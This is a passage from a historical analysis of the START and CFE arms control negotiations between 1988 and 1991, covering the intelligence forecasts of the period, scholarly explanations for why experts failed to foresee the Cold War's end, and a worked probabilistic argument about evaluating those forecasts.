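In January 1988, a month after signing the INF Treaty, the Reagan administration hoped to have START ready within about six months. In April 1989, American intelligence analysts expected the new talks on conventional forces in Europe to be protracted. The conventional treaty nevertheless came first, in November 1990, and START followed eight months later.

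### Why START was not ready in 1988

Reagan wanted a START treaty before he left office, but only if it was a good one, according to a summary of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *National Security Planning Group minutes*. In instructions released by the Reagan Library, his officials told the American delegation to aim for a summit in the first half of 1988 but not to negotiate against an arbitrary deadline.

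The two sides soon settled most of the numbers. In January 1989, the Heritage Foundation's *In Nuclear Arms Talks, Go Slow on START*, which argued for delay, listed a limit of 6,000 warheads for each side, with up to 4,900 on ballistic missiles. Both figures went into the 1991 treaty unchanged. Two of the hardest disputes were over SDI and nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. The two governments argued about them for much of three years, but the finished treaty limited neither.

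Moscow wanted to limit sea-launched cruise missiles, which the US Navy was putting on many of its vessels. A nuclear cruise missile looks almost the same as a conventional one, so inspectors would have had to examine missiles aboard warships. Washington insisted on airtight verification, which a writer for the Naval Submarine League considered virtually impossible. The Navy opposed both the inspections and the limits. Savranskaya and Blanton (2009), in *Bush and Gorbachev at Malta*, argue that the Navy was putting its own interests before the country's, because such missiles could threaten far more coastal cities in America than in the Soviet Union.

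SDI was still a problem because Moscow had stopped linking it to the INF Treaty but not to START. At the Washington summit of December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev had agreed on wording that each side could read in its own way. They would observe the ABM Treaty "as signed in 1972", carry out the testing it permitted, and not withdraw from it for a set period. The Americans thought this allowed them to test weapons in space, and the Soviets disagreed. After the set period, each side would be "free to decide its own course of action". The Americans took this as a right to deploy defences, while the Soviets said that either side would have to withdraw from the treaty first.

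Scowcroft sent Bush papers on these disputes in June 1989 (Scowcroft 1989, *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). By then the Americans had offered to keep no more than 15 test satellites in orbit at once, but this had not persuaded Moscow. Officials expected the next series of American tests, due to run until mid-1992, to comply even with the restrictive reading of the ABM Treaty, so Washington was holding out for a right it did not plan to use for about three years.

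The American election slowed the talks further. The National Security Archive blames cautious advisers, chiefly Frank Carlucci at the Pentagon and Colin Powell at the White House. It also blames Bush, who needed conservative support for his campaign and was in no hurry to advance arms control. American officials suspected the Soviets of stalling too, hoping that a new president or Congress would cut back SDI. Both accounts may be right, since Gorbachev could press for quick missile cuts while his negotiators waited for better terms on defences.

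### The pause

On 9 February 1989, three weeks after taking office, Bush told Congress that "prudence and common sense" required a review of policy towards Moscow. The National Interest's *George Bush and the Spring of 1989* presents this as moderation, describing Bush as neither a bellicose Cold Warrior nor a naive optimist. Bush formally ordered the review on 15 February. Kissinger, who had carried a letter from Bush to Gorbachev in January, offered to act as a private channel on the future of Eastern Europe, but the administration eventually declined. The nuclear talks in Geneva did not resume until June.

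The review changed little in the American position on START. Early in June, Davis (1989) explained in *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* that officials had concentrated on chances to put a "Bush imprint" on the treaty and on American proposals that needed changing because "we could not take 'yes' for an answer". Weinberger had a similar worry about the zero option in 1981. Scowcroft's papers described the inherited limits on missiles and warheads as acceptable. Later in June, Scowcroft advised Bush in *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)* to keep the existing positions on testing and deploying defences.

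Chernyaev titled his chapter on this period "The Lost Year", and Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, titled his "Washington Fumbles". Savranskaya and Blanton argue that the pause delayed cuts in strategic and tactical weapons by at least two years, and that by 1991 Gorbachev no longer had the power at home to carry out his side of an agreement.

Two years seems too high an estimate of the delay to START. Bush's review took up about five of the thirty months between his inauguration and the signing, and Moscow itself linked START to the ABM Treaty until September 1989. Savranskaya and Blanton also blame later delays on the Navy and on Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense. Their argument is stronger for tactical nuclear weapons, because Bush could withdraw American ones without a treaty. But in early 1989 NATO still faced much larger Soviet armies in Eastern Europe and relied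 on those weapons to deter them.

Scowcroft remembered that the détente of the 1970s had soured. In memoirs quoted by Fischer, he wrote that Gorbachev was potentially more dangerous than earlier Soviet leaders, because each of them had eventually ended the West's wishful thinking by doing something aggressive. James Baker, the new secretary of state, thought Gorbachev was trying to split NATO. In his 12 May speech presenting the results of the review, Bush offered to "move beyond containment" but said that Moscow would have to earn a new relationship.

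The possibility that Gorbachev would fall could be a reason either to wait or to hurry. If hardliners replaced him, the West might regret any forces it had already given up. But START would oblige Moscow to eliminate weapons under inspection, and a hostile successor would need years to rebuild them. MacEachin's academics had put the chance of Gorbachev's removal at 30 per cent. If they meant over three years, that is about 11 per cent a year, a considerable risk to take for a policy review. Caution made more sense for the defence budget, or for Soviet promises that nobody could check, than for START.

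### The Estimate of April 1989

While the review was under way, the intelligence agencies completed the Estimate in which Blackwell had wanted to set out their disagreements. That Estimate, the National Intelligence Council's *Soviet Policy Toward the West* (1989), recorded agreement about the next five to seven years and disagreement about what would follow. Analysts who saw Gorbachev's policies as tactics pointed to earlier reforms and détentes that had not lasted, while those who saw lasting change cited the withdrawal from Afghanistan and Moscow's growing tolerance of power sharing in Eastern Europe. Most analysts thought the process, if it continued, would probably change Soviet behaviour permanently, whether or not Gorbachev intended this.

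The disagreement mattered less for arms control than it might seem, because even if Gorbachev only wanted a breathing space, the West still had good reason to get Soviet weapons destroyed while he needed one.

The full text contains a number of specific forecasts, and most of those about Soviet concessions were good.

| Forecast in April 1989 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moscow will accept a looser link between START and the ABM Treaty | It dropped its demand for an American pledge to stay in the ABM Treaty in September 1989 |
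| Moscow may settle for a simple declaration on sea-launched cruise missiles | Both sides made declarations outside the treaty |
| Gorbachev will dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Washington said broke the ABM Treaty, if START requires it | The Soviets agreed to dismantle it in September 1989 |
| Gorbachev will probably announce a unilateral cut in short-range nuclear weapons, perhaps within the year | He announced one in May 1989 |
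| Talks on conventional forces will be protracted | The parties signed the CFE Treaty 19 months later |
| Moscow will not condone serious steps towards German reunification | Germany united in October 1990 and stayed in NATO |
| Gorbachev will probably remain in power | He resigned in December 1991 |

The analysts understood what Gorbachev would concede in negotiations, but not how quickly events elsewhere would overtake him. Fischer also finds that many Estimates of these years correctly anticipated a development but misjudged how long it would take. German unification within NATO came so suddenly that none of the Estimates he collected mentions Soviet consent to it.

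The agencies also said they would be persuaded that Moscow was changing if, over the next two to three years, they saw real liberalisation in Eastern Europe, full implementation of the announced force cuts, and a substantial conversion of arms factories to civilian production. Setting these tests partly answered the academic's complaint that analysts always postponed the real test. Before the end of 1989, Moscow had allowed communist governments to fall across most of Eastern Europe.

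### The conventional forces treaty

The earlier Vienna talks, which ran from 1973 to early 1989, dealt mainly with troop numbers in central Europe, and the two sides never agreed on how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there. The CFE negotiations, which opened in March 1989, covered tanks, artillery and aircraft from the Atlantic to the Urals. Heavy weapons are easier to count than soldiers and matter more in a surprise attack.

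A better method would not have helped much if Moscow had still wanted to keep its lead. The Special Estimate of November 1988 had said that the Pact would not accept NATO's demand for far larger Eastern cuts. After the unilateral reductions of December, Thomson (1989), an analyst at the research organisation RAND, told a Senate subcommittee in *Implications of the Gorbachev Force Cuts* that an agreement along the lines NATO wanted now seemed possible. He was right, and he made this judgement before most of the negotiating had taken place.

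In May, Gorbachev told Baker in Moscow that the Pact would propose deeper conventional cuts, and he announced his unilateral cut in short-range nuclear weapons. This was awkward for Washington, which wanted to modernise its own short-range missiles in West Germany despite strong public opposition there. Later that month, at a NATO summit in Brussels, Bush proposed cuts in both alliances' weapons and in American and Soviet troops in Europe. He wanted an agreement within six months to a year. He was partly trying to take the initiative back from Gorbachev, but his proposal also sped up the talks.

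Western governments could meanwhile check whether Gorbachev was making the unilateral cuts he had promised. Aspin, who had wanted to see whether Soviet forces lost their ability to attack, led a congressional delegation to East Germany and the Soviet Union in August. According to the House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the Soviet Union's Unilateral Force Reductions* (1989), the withdrawals from Eastern Europe appeared to be on schedule. But the Soviets were transferring armoured vehicles and anti-tank weapons from the departing divisions to those that stayed, and the delegation saw no sign that they were destroying large numbers of the tanks they removed.

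Some suspected deliberate deception. Several experts with the delegation thought the General Staff was more likely trying to limit the damage from cuts Gorbachev had forced on it, since Akhromeyev had opposed any unilateral reduction throughout 1988. In October the National Intelligence Council concluded that the withdrawal was real. Its analysts thought Moscow was too committed to the CFE talks to risk them for a small advantage the West would soon discover.

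The revolutions of that autumn changed the purpose of the talks. The negotiators had planned equal ceilings for two alliances, and now one was breaking up. Early in 1990 the new governments in Hungary and Czechoslovakia persuaded Moscow to take all its troops home by the middle of 1991. The Soviet Union would therefore lose its forward positions whatever the negotiators in Vienna agreed. Bush's proposed limit of 275,000 troops for each superpower in allied countries in Europe was soon out of date, and the final treaty did not limit troops.

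Both sides still had reasons to finish the CFE Treaty. NATO wanted Gorbachev to sign a legal limit on the Soviet army itself while he was still in office. Moscow was losing its allies, and the treaty would at least cap the weapons of NATO, which would include a united Germany. A settlement on Germany in September 1990 also limited the size of the German armed forces, which eased Soviet fears. Two months later, 22 countries signed the treaty.

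The revolutions probably explain the speed of the last stage better than they explain the start, because Moscow had already accepted the principle of equal ceilings by the summer of 1989, before any communist government had fallen. The Soviet military again weakened the effect of an agreement, this time by moving thousands of tanks east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply, before it was signed. The House committee had pointed out in 1989 that moving tanks was much easier to reverse than destroying them, although tanks beyond the Urals would take longer to reach the West.

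### START is signed

The largest Soviet concession on START came in September 1989, when Shevardnadze visited Baker in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. According to the State Department's *Preface* to its volume of START documents, the Soviets dropped their long-standing demand that the treaty depend on an American promise to stay in the ABM Treaty.

Bush's advisers remained wary. Before the Malta summit in December 1989, Rowny, by now an adviser to Baker, warned of "potential risks and few gains" in discussing START. The advisers also assumed that Gorbachev would press for American troops to leave Europe, although he had said publicly that he wanted them to stay, and he repeated this to Bush in person. After Malta, Bush committed to an ambitious programme of arms control before the next summit, in June 1990. Condoleezza Rice of the National Security Council staff wrote that "the bureaucracy must not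 get in the way". But the June summit brought only slow progress, according to the National Security Archive, and there was still no treaty to sign.

Congress also pressed Bush for an agreement. In February 1990 Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner told him that his new missiles, the B-2 bomber and SDI would lose their funding without a major breakthrough in arms control. Officials in the early 1980s had negotiated partly to win support for new missiles in Europe, but Bush now needed an agreement to save his weapons programmes. He responded in March by proposing a ban, first on mobile missiles with multiple warheads and later on all land-based missiles of this kind. Moscow did not accept this for START, but the wider ban became the basis of the next treaty.

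Early in 1991, after the Gulf War and with the Soviet economy in steep decline, Bush told his officials to reach an agreement quickly. The negotiators finished on 29 July, and Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Moscow two days later. On 19 August hardliners, including Yazov, the defence minister, tried to overthrow Gorbachev. If the negotiations had taken another three weeks, there might have been no Soviet leader willing or able to sign.

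### Three weeks in September

The coup collapsed within days but left doubts about who would control the Soviet arsenal. In a Special Estimate that September, which Fischer reprints, the agencies thought the republics would most likely form a "loose association" over the next year. Even in that fairly hopeful case, they wrote, some republics might insist on keeping tactical nuclear weapons as protection against Russia. If the union disintegrated, which they thought least likely, terrorists might get the weapons, or republics might use them in a war with each other.

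A treaty on tactical weapons would have taken years, and inspectors would have struggled to count objects as small as artillery shells. On 5 September 1991 Bush asked his advisers for ideas, and a small group worked on them in secret. He announced the first of the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives on 27 September. The History News Network's *Unilateral U.S. nuclear pullback in 1991 matched by rapid Soviet cuts* (2016) describes how Bush telephoned Gorbachev that day to warn him. Gorbachev called back on 5 October with Soviet measures that matched the American ones and in some cases went further.

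Bush's order removed nuclear cruise missiles from American ships and submarines less than two months after the United States had kept them out of START. The Navy had resisted limits that required inspectors on its ships, but the order required none. The ground-launched nuclear weapons the order covered had also lost most of their purpose, because Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe and American nuclear shells fired from western Germany would have landed in the east of the newly unified country.

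A forecaster in early September would have had very little to go on, because Bush had not yet decided anything, there were no negotiations to follow, and he did not need the Senate's approval. The agencies had at least identified the danger he was responding to.

### Too much optimism after 1991

In the September 1991 Estimate, the agencies also expected Russia and its associates to keep to the existing treaties and seek deeper cuts. They were right for a while. In January 1993 Bush and Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, signed START II, which would have banned all land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Belarus, Ukraine and Kazakhstan had already agreed to join the first START treaty.

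Gassert, Geiger and Wentker write in *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It* that few people in 1987 thought all nuclear weapons could be abolished, but people did believe a new way of thinking had taken hold in international relations. In November 1990, two days after the signing of the CFE Treaty, 34 leaders signed a charter for a new Europe that expressed much the same hope. The arsenals kept shrinking for decades, as the optimists expected, but the agreements did not last as long as they had expected.

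START II never took effect. Russia ratified it only in 2000, with conditions, and abandoned it in June 2002 when the United States left the ABM Treaty. The dispute over missile defence thus continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Russia stopped observing the CFE Treaty in 2007 and formally left it in 2023, after which the NATO members suspended it.

The INF Treaty lasted 32 years. In 2014 the Obama administration publicly accused Russia of breaking it by developing a new missile. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Gassert and his co-authors add that both countries felt constrained by it because China, which was not a party, was building missiles that they were forbidden to have.

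The first START treaty expired in 2009. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit on deployed strategic warheads to 1,550 for each side. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments had not formally agreed to this when New START expired in February 2026, and no successor was ready.

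## After 1991: explanations of the miss, and whether it was a mistake

After the Soviet Union dissolved, scholars began to argue about why so few of them had foreseen any of this. In the winter of 1992–93 the historian John Lewis Gaddis published *International Relations Theory and the End of the Cold War*, an essay accusing political scientists of failing by their own standard. They had wanted to make the study of world politics scientific, and a science should be able to forecast, but none of their main schools had foreseen how the Cold War would end. Gaddis concluded that their methods forecast no better than the old-fashioned ones they were meant to replace.

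Few people disputed the experts' poor record. Kitchen writes in *Understanding the End of the Cold War* (2010) that academics in the field almost universally failed to predict the end of the Cold War. Stephanson points out in *Simplicissimus* that Gaddis's *The Long Peace* celebrated the Cold War's stability just as it was coming to an end. Gaddis later returned to one of his own predictions in *How the Cold War Might End: An Exercise in Faulty Prediction* (1992).

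J. David Singer, one of the political scientists Gaddis had singled out, replied in *Prediction, Explanation, and the Soviet Exit from the Cold War*. He distinguished between the end of the Soviet state, the end of the armed rivalry, and the change in Soviet policy that connected them. The arms control agreements belong mainly with the change in policy. They were themselves a surprise. Granieri says in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect* that few people predicted the INF Treaty, and Savranskaya says in *Bringing Down the Walls* that nobody in 1985 imagined the Cold War ending through arms control agreements. But much of the writing about the miss concerns the Soviet collapse or the revolutions of 1989, and it does not always apply to the treaties.

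Singer also thought historians had done no better than political scientists. Paul Kennedy, one of the few to make a prediction, wrote in 1987 that the Soviet empire would continue as a heavily armed superpower. Singer himself had published a scenario in 1986 that was roughly right about the year but wrong about almost everything else. In it, the Cold War ended abruptly in 1988. The downing of an intruding aircraft led to an American nuclear strike on an East German city, Moscow publicised the horror instead of retaliating, and Americans voted out their government.

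Wohlforth (1998), in *Reality Check*, argues that a theory deserves credit only for predicting an outcome as the result of a particular cause. He notes that many people had predicted the end of the Cold War, but that some of them expected it to end in a hot war. Among theorists of international relations, he found one prediction that met his standard. James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett thought the rivalry would end if the Soviet Union became democratic. Even that prediction does little to explain the INF Treaty, which was signed more than a year before the first contested Soviet elections.

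The best defence against Gaddis is that general theories of politics are not meant to predict when events will happen. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, concedes that such theories can give only rough odds and little indication of timing. He adds that scholars knew this before 1989, so the surprise taught them nothing new about their theories. That is fair, but it also makes the theories very hard to prove wrong. Wohlforth himself had complained in 1998 that scholars rarely spelled out what evidence their arguments implied, so that new documents could not settle the debate.

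### Economic decline

Wohlforth is a realist, meaning that he explains what states do mainly by the balance of power between them. In his account, a declining Soviet Union could lash out, hold its position or retreat. Lashing out made no sense for the weaker side in a world with nuclear weapons. Holding its position meant rising costs, with little hope of splitting the Western allies from the United States. Retreat was therefore likely under any leader.

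*Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2000) added evidence that the pressure was worse than outsiders had realised. By Gorbachev's figures, 20 billion of the 25 billion roubles the state spent on science went to military research. Western firms were spreading production and research across borders, and the Soviet Union was shut out, partly because Western governments restricted technology exports to it. Soviet leaders recognised that only a milder foreign policy would loosen those restrictions.

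Brooks and Wohlforth's best evidence comes from people who disliked Gorbachev's reforms. Marshal Akhromeyev told Shultz in December 1987 that his country was in trouble, adding, "That is why we made such a lopsided deal on INF." Yazov, who later joined the coup against Gorbachev, said in an interview that the Soviet Union had "simply lacked the power" to go on opposing the NATO countries. Brooks and Wohlforth treat the change in foreign policy separately from the Soviet collapse, because most of what Soviet conservatives later held against Gorbachev was the break-up of the union.

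Robert English, in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, objects that they neglect the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev, whose ideas shaped his response to the decline. The timing supports him, at least for missiles, because Gorbachev's predecessors also knew about the decline and offered nothing similar. Wohlforth answers that Gorbachev did not retreat at first either. He tried to speed up the existing system and moved to deep cuts and radical reform only when that failed, since each further year of decline made it harder to believe the trouble was temporary.

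Decline explains the troop cuts of December 1988 well, but it explains the INF Treaty less well. Brooks and Wohlforth date the evident failure of Gorbachev's first economic programme to 1987, but he had already offered to remove all Soviet intermediate-range missiles from Europe at Reykjavik in October 1986. They also acknowledge that many hardliners who accepted the need for retreat still fought particular concessions, which suggests that decline is a better explanation of Moscow's desire for agreements than of their terms.

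If Soviet decline made retreat the most likely course, analysts who knew about the decline should have given retreat better odds, and the American agencies had been writing about Soviet economic trouble for years. Decline still partly excuses the forecasters, because the budget deficit, the shortages and the technological lag were all worse than they knew. Wohlforth (2011), in *No one loves a realist explanation*, finds that realist explanations have stood up well to new evidence, but he is judging how well they explain a known outcome. The philosopher Leszek Kołakowski joked, according to the New York Review of Books, that anyone can find an infinite number of explanations for any event.

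### Concealed opinions and experienced analysts

The economist Timur Kuran proposed that some revolutions surprise nearly everyone because people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. As a result, nobody can tell how many others feel the same. Kuran (1989) developed the idea from the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions and applied it to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991).

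For example, suppose ten people would each join a protest if enough others were already protesting. One needs nobody, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine. The first person protests alone, because everyone else needs at least two others. Then one of the two who needed two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That person joins, which brings in the next person, and so on until all ten are protesting. Even an accurate survey of private opinions would have found almost the same opinions the day before.

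Kuran adds that such a revolution looks inevitable afterwards, because people then reveal grievances they had hidden. It may not have been inevitable. The protest in Leipzig on 9 October 1989, for example, might have ended in bloodshed, since the East German authorities had assembled eight thousand men and told hospitals to prepare beds for possible victims.

The theory's weakness is that it fits too many cases. A quiet country may be content, or it may be fragile because its people hide their discontent, and a forecaster cannot easily tell which. The theory also has limited bearing on the treaties, because a few men in the Politburo could quickly decide to give up the SS-20s without any public protest. Concealment did play a part in that decision, since Soviet officers had kept their studies of nuclear war largely to themselves and officials who doubted the old policies had good reason to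 keep quiet. But a change at the top brought those opinions out. Kuran's argument applies most directly to the last stage of the CFE talks, when the revolutions moved faster than the negotiations.

Experience may also have made analysts slower to recognise change. In *Counterfactual History*, Tetlock (2015) reports a remark by John McLaughlin of the CIA that the analysts quickest to see East Germany disintegrating were new to the subject, and that the veterans were the slowest. Tetlock compared this to an experiment by the psychologists Bruner and Potter, in which people tried to recognise a picture as it gradually came into focus. Those who watched from the first blurred stage did worse than those who began about halfway through, because they had formed wrong guesses and found them hard to give up.

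The story is second-hand, and Tetlock sets it during McLaughlin's time as the agency's deputy director, which began about a decade after East Germany disappeared, so some details may be wrong. Nobody seems to have counted how often newcomers also predicted collapses that never happened. The remark is about a state collapsing, whereas some of the better judgments about who might change Soviet policy came from people with long experience, such as Archie Brown, who singled out Gorbachev in 1983.

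Other explanations concern only the Soviet collapse. *Why did we get the end of the Cold War wrong?* (Cox, 2009) blames the specialists' theories of the Soviet system, which led most of them to think it would last despite its problems. Stansfield Turner, a former head of the CIA, thought that the bureaucracy had filtered out its better analysts, a process that also affected the 1988 forecasts of troop cuts. *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz, 2008) argues that nobody could have given a firm forecast in the late 1970s, because a more ruthless leader might have held the country together for another ten or fifteen years and a more flexible one might have managed a soft landing.

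Believing that the Soviet Union would last should not have stopped anyone from predicting arms treaties. If anything, a treaty required the Soviet state to survive long enough to sign it and destroy the weapons.

### Fixed images of the adversary

In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis had argued that officials tend to fit new information into what they already believe about another country. Officials who believe a country is hostile may see its threats as proof of hostility and its concessions as traps. They can hold that belief for years without seeing anything they would count as evidence against it.

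James Richter describes how such images affected both governments in the Cold War. Each feared that any accommodation would encourage the other to demand more, which hampered negotiations. This fear can sustain itself, because if neither side offers much, neither learns how the other would respond to an offer.

In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, Raymond Garthoff found a related weakness in American intelligence. Analysts treated Soviet intentions as a fixed fact to discover and, with rare exceptions, did not consider that Soviet plans might depend on what the United States did. They also tended to assume the worst plausible case, because they reasoned that underestimating a threat could bring disaster while overestimating it would only lead to excessive precautions. In December 1957 they estimated that the Soviet Union might have up to 500 intercontinental missiles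 by mid-1961, when it actually had four.

That habit matters for the treaties because an analyst who takes Soviet aims as given can ask whether Moscow will accept an offer, but is less likely to ask what would have to change in Moscow or Washington before it would. The second question is the most useful one. Garthoff also mentions a precedent that forecasters might have used in 1988. In January 1960 Nikita Khrushchev announced a plan to cut Soviet military manpower by a third, more than three times the share Gorbachev announced at the United Nations.

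Still, hostile images had some basis. Most of the American forecasts of August 1983 rested on a dim view of Soviet leaders, and most of those forecasts came true. Jervis himself accepted that it is often reasonable to interpret ambiguous evidence in light of what one already knows. It is also easy to call any belief a "fixed image" after it has turned out to be wrong. To support that charge, a critic has to show that people ignored evidence that should have changed their views at the time.

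Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, offers one way to look for this. Scholars call a signal "costly" if a government with hostile plans would be reluctant to send it. Destroying modern missiles under inspection is a costly signal, unlike a friendly speech. Yarhi-Milo argues that policymakers sometimes ignore costly signals and are moved more by vivid ones, such as a personal meeting, even when a hostile government could easily send them too. If she is right, leaders could learn more quickly from a summit than from a treaty.

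### Dependence on who leads

Much of the uncertainty in 1983 was about individuals. In an account of his book *The Human Factor* for Rorotoko, Brown attributes the change in Soviet policy to new ideas, bold leadership and the power of Gorbachev's post. In the book, he rejects the popular view that Western strength had left Moscow no alternative. A lower-ranking party official could not have changed Soviet policy even with the same ideas, and a General Secretary who lacked them would probably not have tried.

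In *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War*, Leffler (2018) calls Reagan Gorbachev's "minor, yet indispensable" partner. Granieri thinks Reagan's critics and supporters both misread him, because they knew he favoured an arms build-up but did not believe he also wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Four days after Reagan announced the zero option, the television journalist Marvin Kalb half-jokingly asked Weinberger, "Have you always been secret doves?" Some of Reagan's own arms control officials thought his views were "nuts". Shultz, who according to one of Reagan's aides had at first agreed with them, told his staff, "You better get used to it because that's what he thinks."

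If so much depended on individuals, a forecaster in 1983 had a decent excuse for missing Gorbachev, who was one of several possible successors. The excuse is weaker for Reagan, who was already president and had said publicly what he wanted.

Claims about what would have happened under other leaders are hard to check. Greenstein (1998), in *The Impact of Personality on the End of the Cold War*, tries to make such comparisons systematic. Tetlock's experience shows why a systematic approach is needed. In the early 1990s he asked experts whether the Soviet Union would still have existed if Reagan had never been president. Conservatives tended to say that it would, and liberals that it would not. The experts felt they were stating facts, but their answers followed their politics so closely that Tetlock could have used the question as a measure of ideology.

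### The case for a low forecast

All these explanations assume that experts made a mistake, but perhaps they were right that the agreements were unlikely, and the agreements happened anyway.

Suppose that in 1983 a forecaster estimated the chance that the superpowers would ratify a treaty with unequal cuts by working through four steps. The figures below are invented. Each is the chance of a step if the steps above it have happened.

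| Step | Estimate in 1983 | Estimate after Gorbachev's early moves |
|---|---|---|
| A new Soviet leader takes office within five years | 0.9 | 1 |
| He accepts unequal cuts | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| Washington agrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both sides ratify the treaty | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All four | 0.054, about 5% | 0.24, or 24% |

None of the 1983 figures looks foolish, and a forecaster who gave 5 per cent could have defended each one. Andropov was ill, so a change of leader was likely. No Soviet leader had accepted cuts like these, and officials in Washington disagreed about whether they wanted a deal at all. The Senate had never voted on SALT II.

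One could object that the chain counts only one succession, when the Politburo was old and there were in fact two within thirteen months. If each of two successors independently had a 15 per cent chance of accepting unequal cuts, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.85², or about 28 per cent. Even if we generously assume that two successions were as likely as one, the final figure rises only to about 10 per cent. Someone who knew Reagan's views might also have given Washington better than even odds. Using 0.8 for that step as well raises the result to 16 per cent, so a thoughtful optimist in 1983 would still have bet against the treaty.

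The second column depends mostly on the jump from 0.15 to 0.6, which multiplies the odds by 8.5, from 15:85 to 60:40. To justify that jump, the new evidence would have to be 8.5 times as likely to come from a leader who would accept unequal cuts as from one who would not.

Gorbachev's abolition plan of January 1986 could not have done this alone, because Moscow gave up little by proposing it. Moscow conceded more when it accepted on-site inspection at Stockholm and when it offered at Reykjavik to give up the missiles in Europe. If the plan, the inspections and the Reykjavik offer were each only twice as likely from a willing leader as from an unwilling one, together they would multiply the odds that Gorbachev was willing by eight, provided that each was independent evidence. So 0.6 was a reasonable figure by the end of 1986, though it would have been a guess in the summer of 1985.

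An analyst who had updated correctly would still have called a treaty unlikely, because 24 per cent is less than an even chance. This makes slow updating hard to detect in the records. "Unlikely" describes both figures in the bottom row of the table, so an analyst could have used the word in both 1983 and 1986 whether his estimate had changed almost fivefold or not at all.

The odds should have moved again on 28 February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped linking the missiles to SDI. A forecaster might then have given 0.9 for Soviet acceptance and, since the offer now resembled Reagan's own proposal, 0.8 for American agreement. With 0.8 for ratification, the chance of a treaty comes to 58 per cent, which was a good reason to expect one.

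### What one outcome can teach

When an event happens, it supports each forecaster in proportion to the probability he gave it. If one forecaster had given the treaty a 5 per cent chance and another had given it 0.5 per cent, the treaty favours the first by ten to one. Someone who had trusted both equally should raise their confidence in the first from 50 to about 91 per cent after this one event.

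A single outcome cannot settle a disagreement between a forecaster who had given the treaty a 10 per cent chance and one who had given it 5 per cent. The treaty was only twice as likely on the first forecast as on the second, so a reader who had trusted both forecasters equally would now place about 67 per cent of that trust in the first and 33 per cent in the second.

Other forecasts matter too. Suppose the same two people had given the same odds for nine other surprising agreements, none of which came about. Each failure slightly favours the more doubtful forecaster, so after all ten cases the 10 per cent forecaster's lead shrinks from 2 to 1 to about 1.2 to 1. The 5 per cent forecaster would still lead the 0.5 per cent one by more than six to one. The treaties of 1987 to 1991 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether 5 or 10 per cent was the better forecast in 1983, but considerable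 evidence against anyone who had considered them almost impossible.

Hardly anyone had given any figures, let alone figures that low. But some had used words that left little room for doubt, such as "practically zero" in the National Intelligence Council's paper of late 1986 and "will not accept" in the Special Estimate of November 1988. Both date from after Gorbachev took office, when there was more reason to doubt the old assumptions than in 1983.

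### Slow updating

The forecast of November 1988, that the Warsaw Pact would not accept unequal cuts in tanks, is the hardest to excuse. By then Moscow had signed the INF Treaty, which also required unequal cuts, and had begun withdrawing from Afghanistan. An analyst could still reasonably have thought such cuts in tanks unlikely, but "will not" was much too strong.

Singer is harsher, and describes American elites as sitting "slack-jawed and cynical" through the Soviet initiatives of 1985 and 1986. He thinks the failure to respond prolonged the arms race by at least five years. That seems too long, since the INF Treaty came less than three years after Gorbachev took office. It is also unfair to blame anyone for doubting in 1985 that Soviet policy was new, because Gorbachev had not yet decided what he wanted. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, even Shevardnadze and Yakovlev did not completely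 abandon their old assumptions until 1988 or 1989.

So the clearer fault was that experts were slow to update their views after 1985, and the case for this criticism grows stronger from late 1986 onwards. It does not apply to everyone, since the CIA's Soviet analysts saw "a good chance" of unilateral cuts in June 1988. The slowest to change were senior officials such as Gates and Scowcroft, along with the estimates that all the agencies had to sign.

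In *The United States and the End of the Cold War*, Haas (2007) gives the best reason to doubt this judgment. He compared when American leaders changed their minds about the Soviet threat with when Soviet power, foreign policy and domestic politics changed. The leaders' belief that the Cold War was ending followed domestic reform most closely. They became convinced once they thought that Gorbachev held liberal values and that new institutions would probably protect those values. If so, they were waiting for something harder to reverse than a concession, which is a sensible way to decide whether a rivalry is over. But the concessions were good evidence on the narrower question of whether Moscow would sign a treaty with unequal cuts, and estimating that did not require knowing whether the rivalry was over.

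The charge of slow updating could turn out to be wrong. Private forecasts from 1986 to 1988, with dates and numbers, might show that officials raised their odds with each concession but kept the same cautious wording in official papers. The General Staff's closed archives might show that the military came close to blocking the INF Treaty or the later cuts, in which case low odds were right even late in the process. A count of earlier thaws would also help test the charge. Singer thinks opportunities to end the rivalry appeared every few years after Stalin died in 1953, and none of those before Gorbachev led to deep cuts. If earlier Soviet leaders often gave up as much as Gorbachev did by accepting inspection and making the Reykjavik offer, but then went no further, the doubters of 1987 were following the evidence.

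## 1984 to the present: how the surprise entered research on expert judgment

In the mid-1980s, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who had just received tenure at Berkeley, began to collect dated, numerical forecasts that could show whether experts changed their minds too slowly. His research has become the best-known evidence on how well political experts predict, and he often traces it back to the surprise over Gorbachev.

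### A committee on preventing nuclear war

In 1984 Tetlock was serving on a committee of the National Research Council, the operating arm of the American national academies, that was looking for ways the social sciences could help prevent nuclear war. In a 2022 profile, Krueger quotes him as saying that the members "had no metric for gauging our proximity to nuclear war". The superpowers had never fought one, so nobody could check a claim that the danger had risen or fallen. Politicians and commentators made confident claims anyway, and nobody knew how their earlier claims had turned out.

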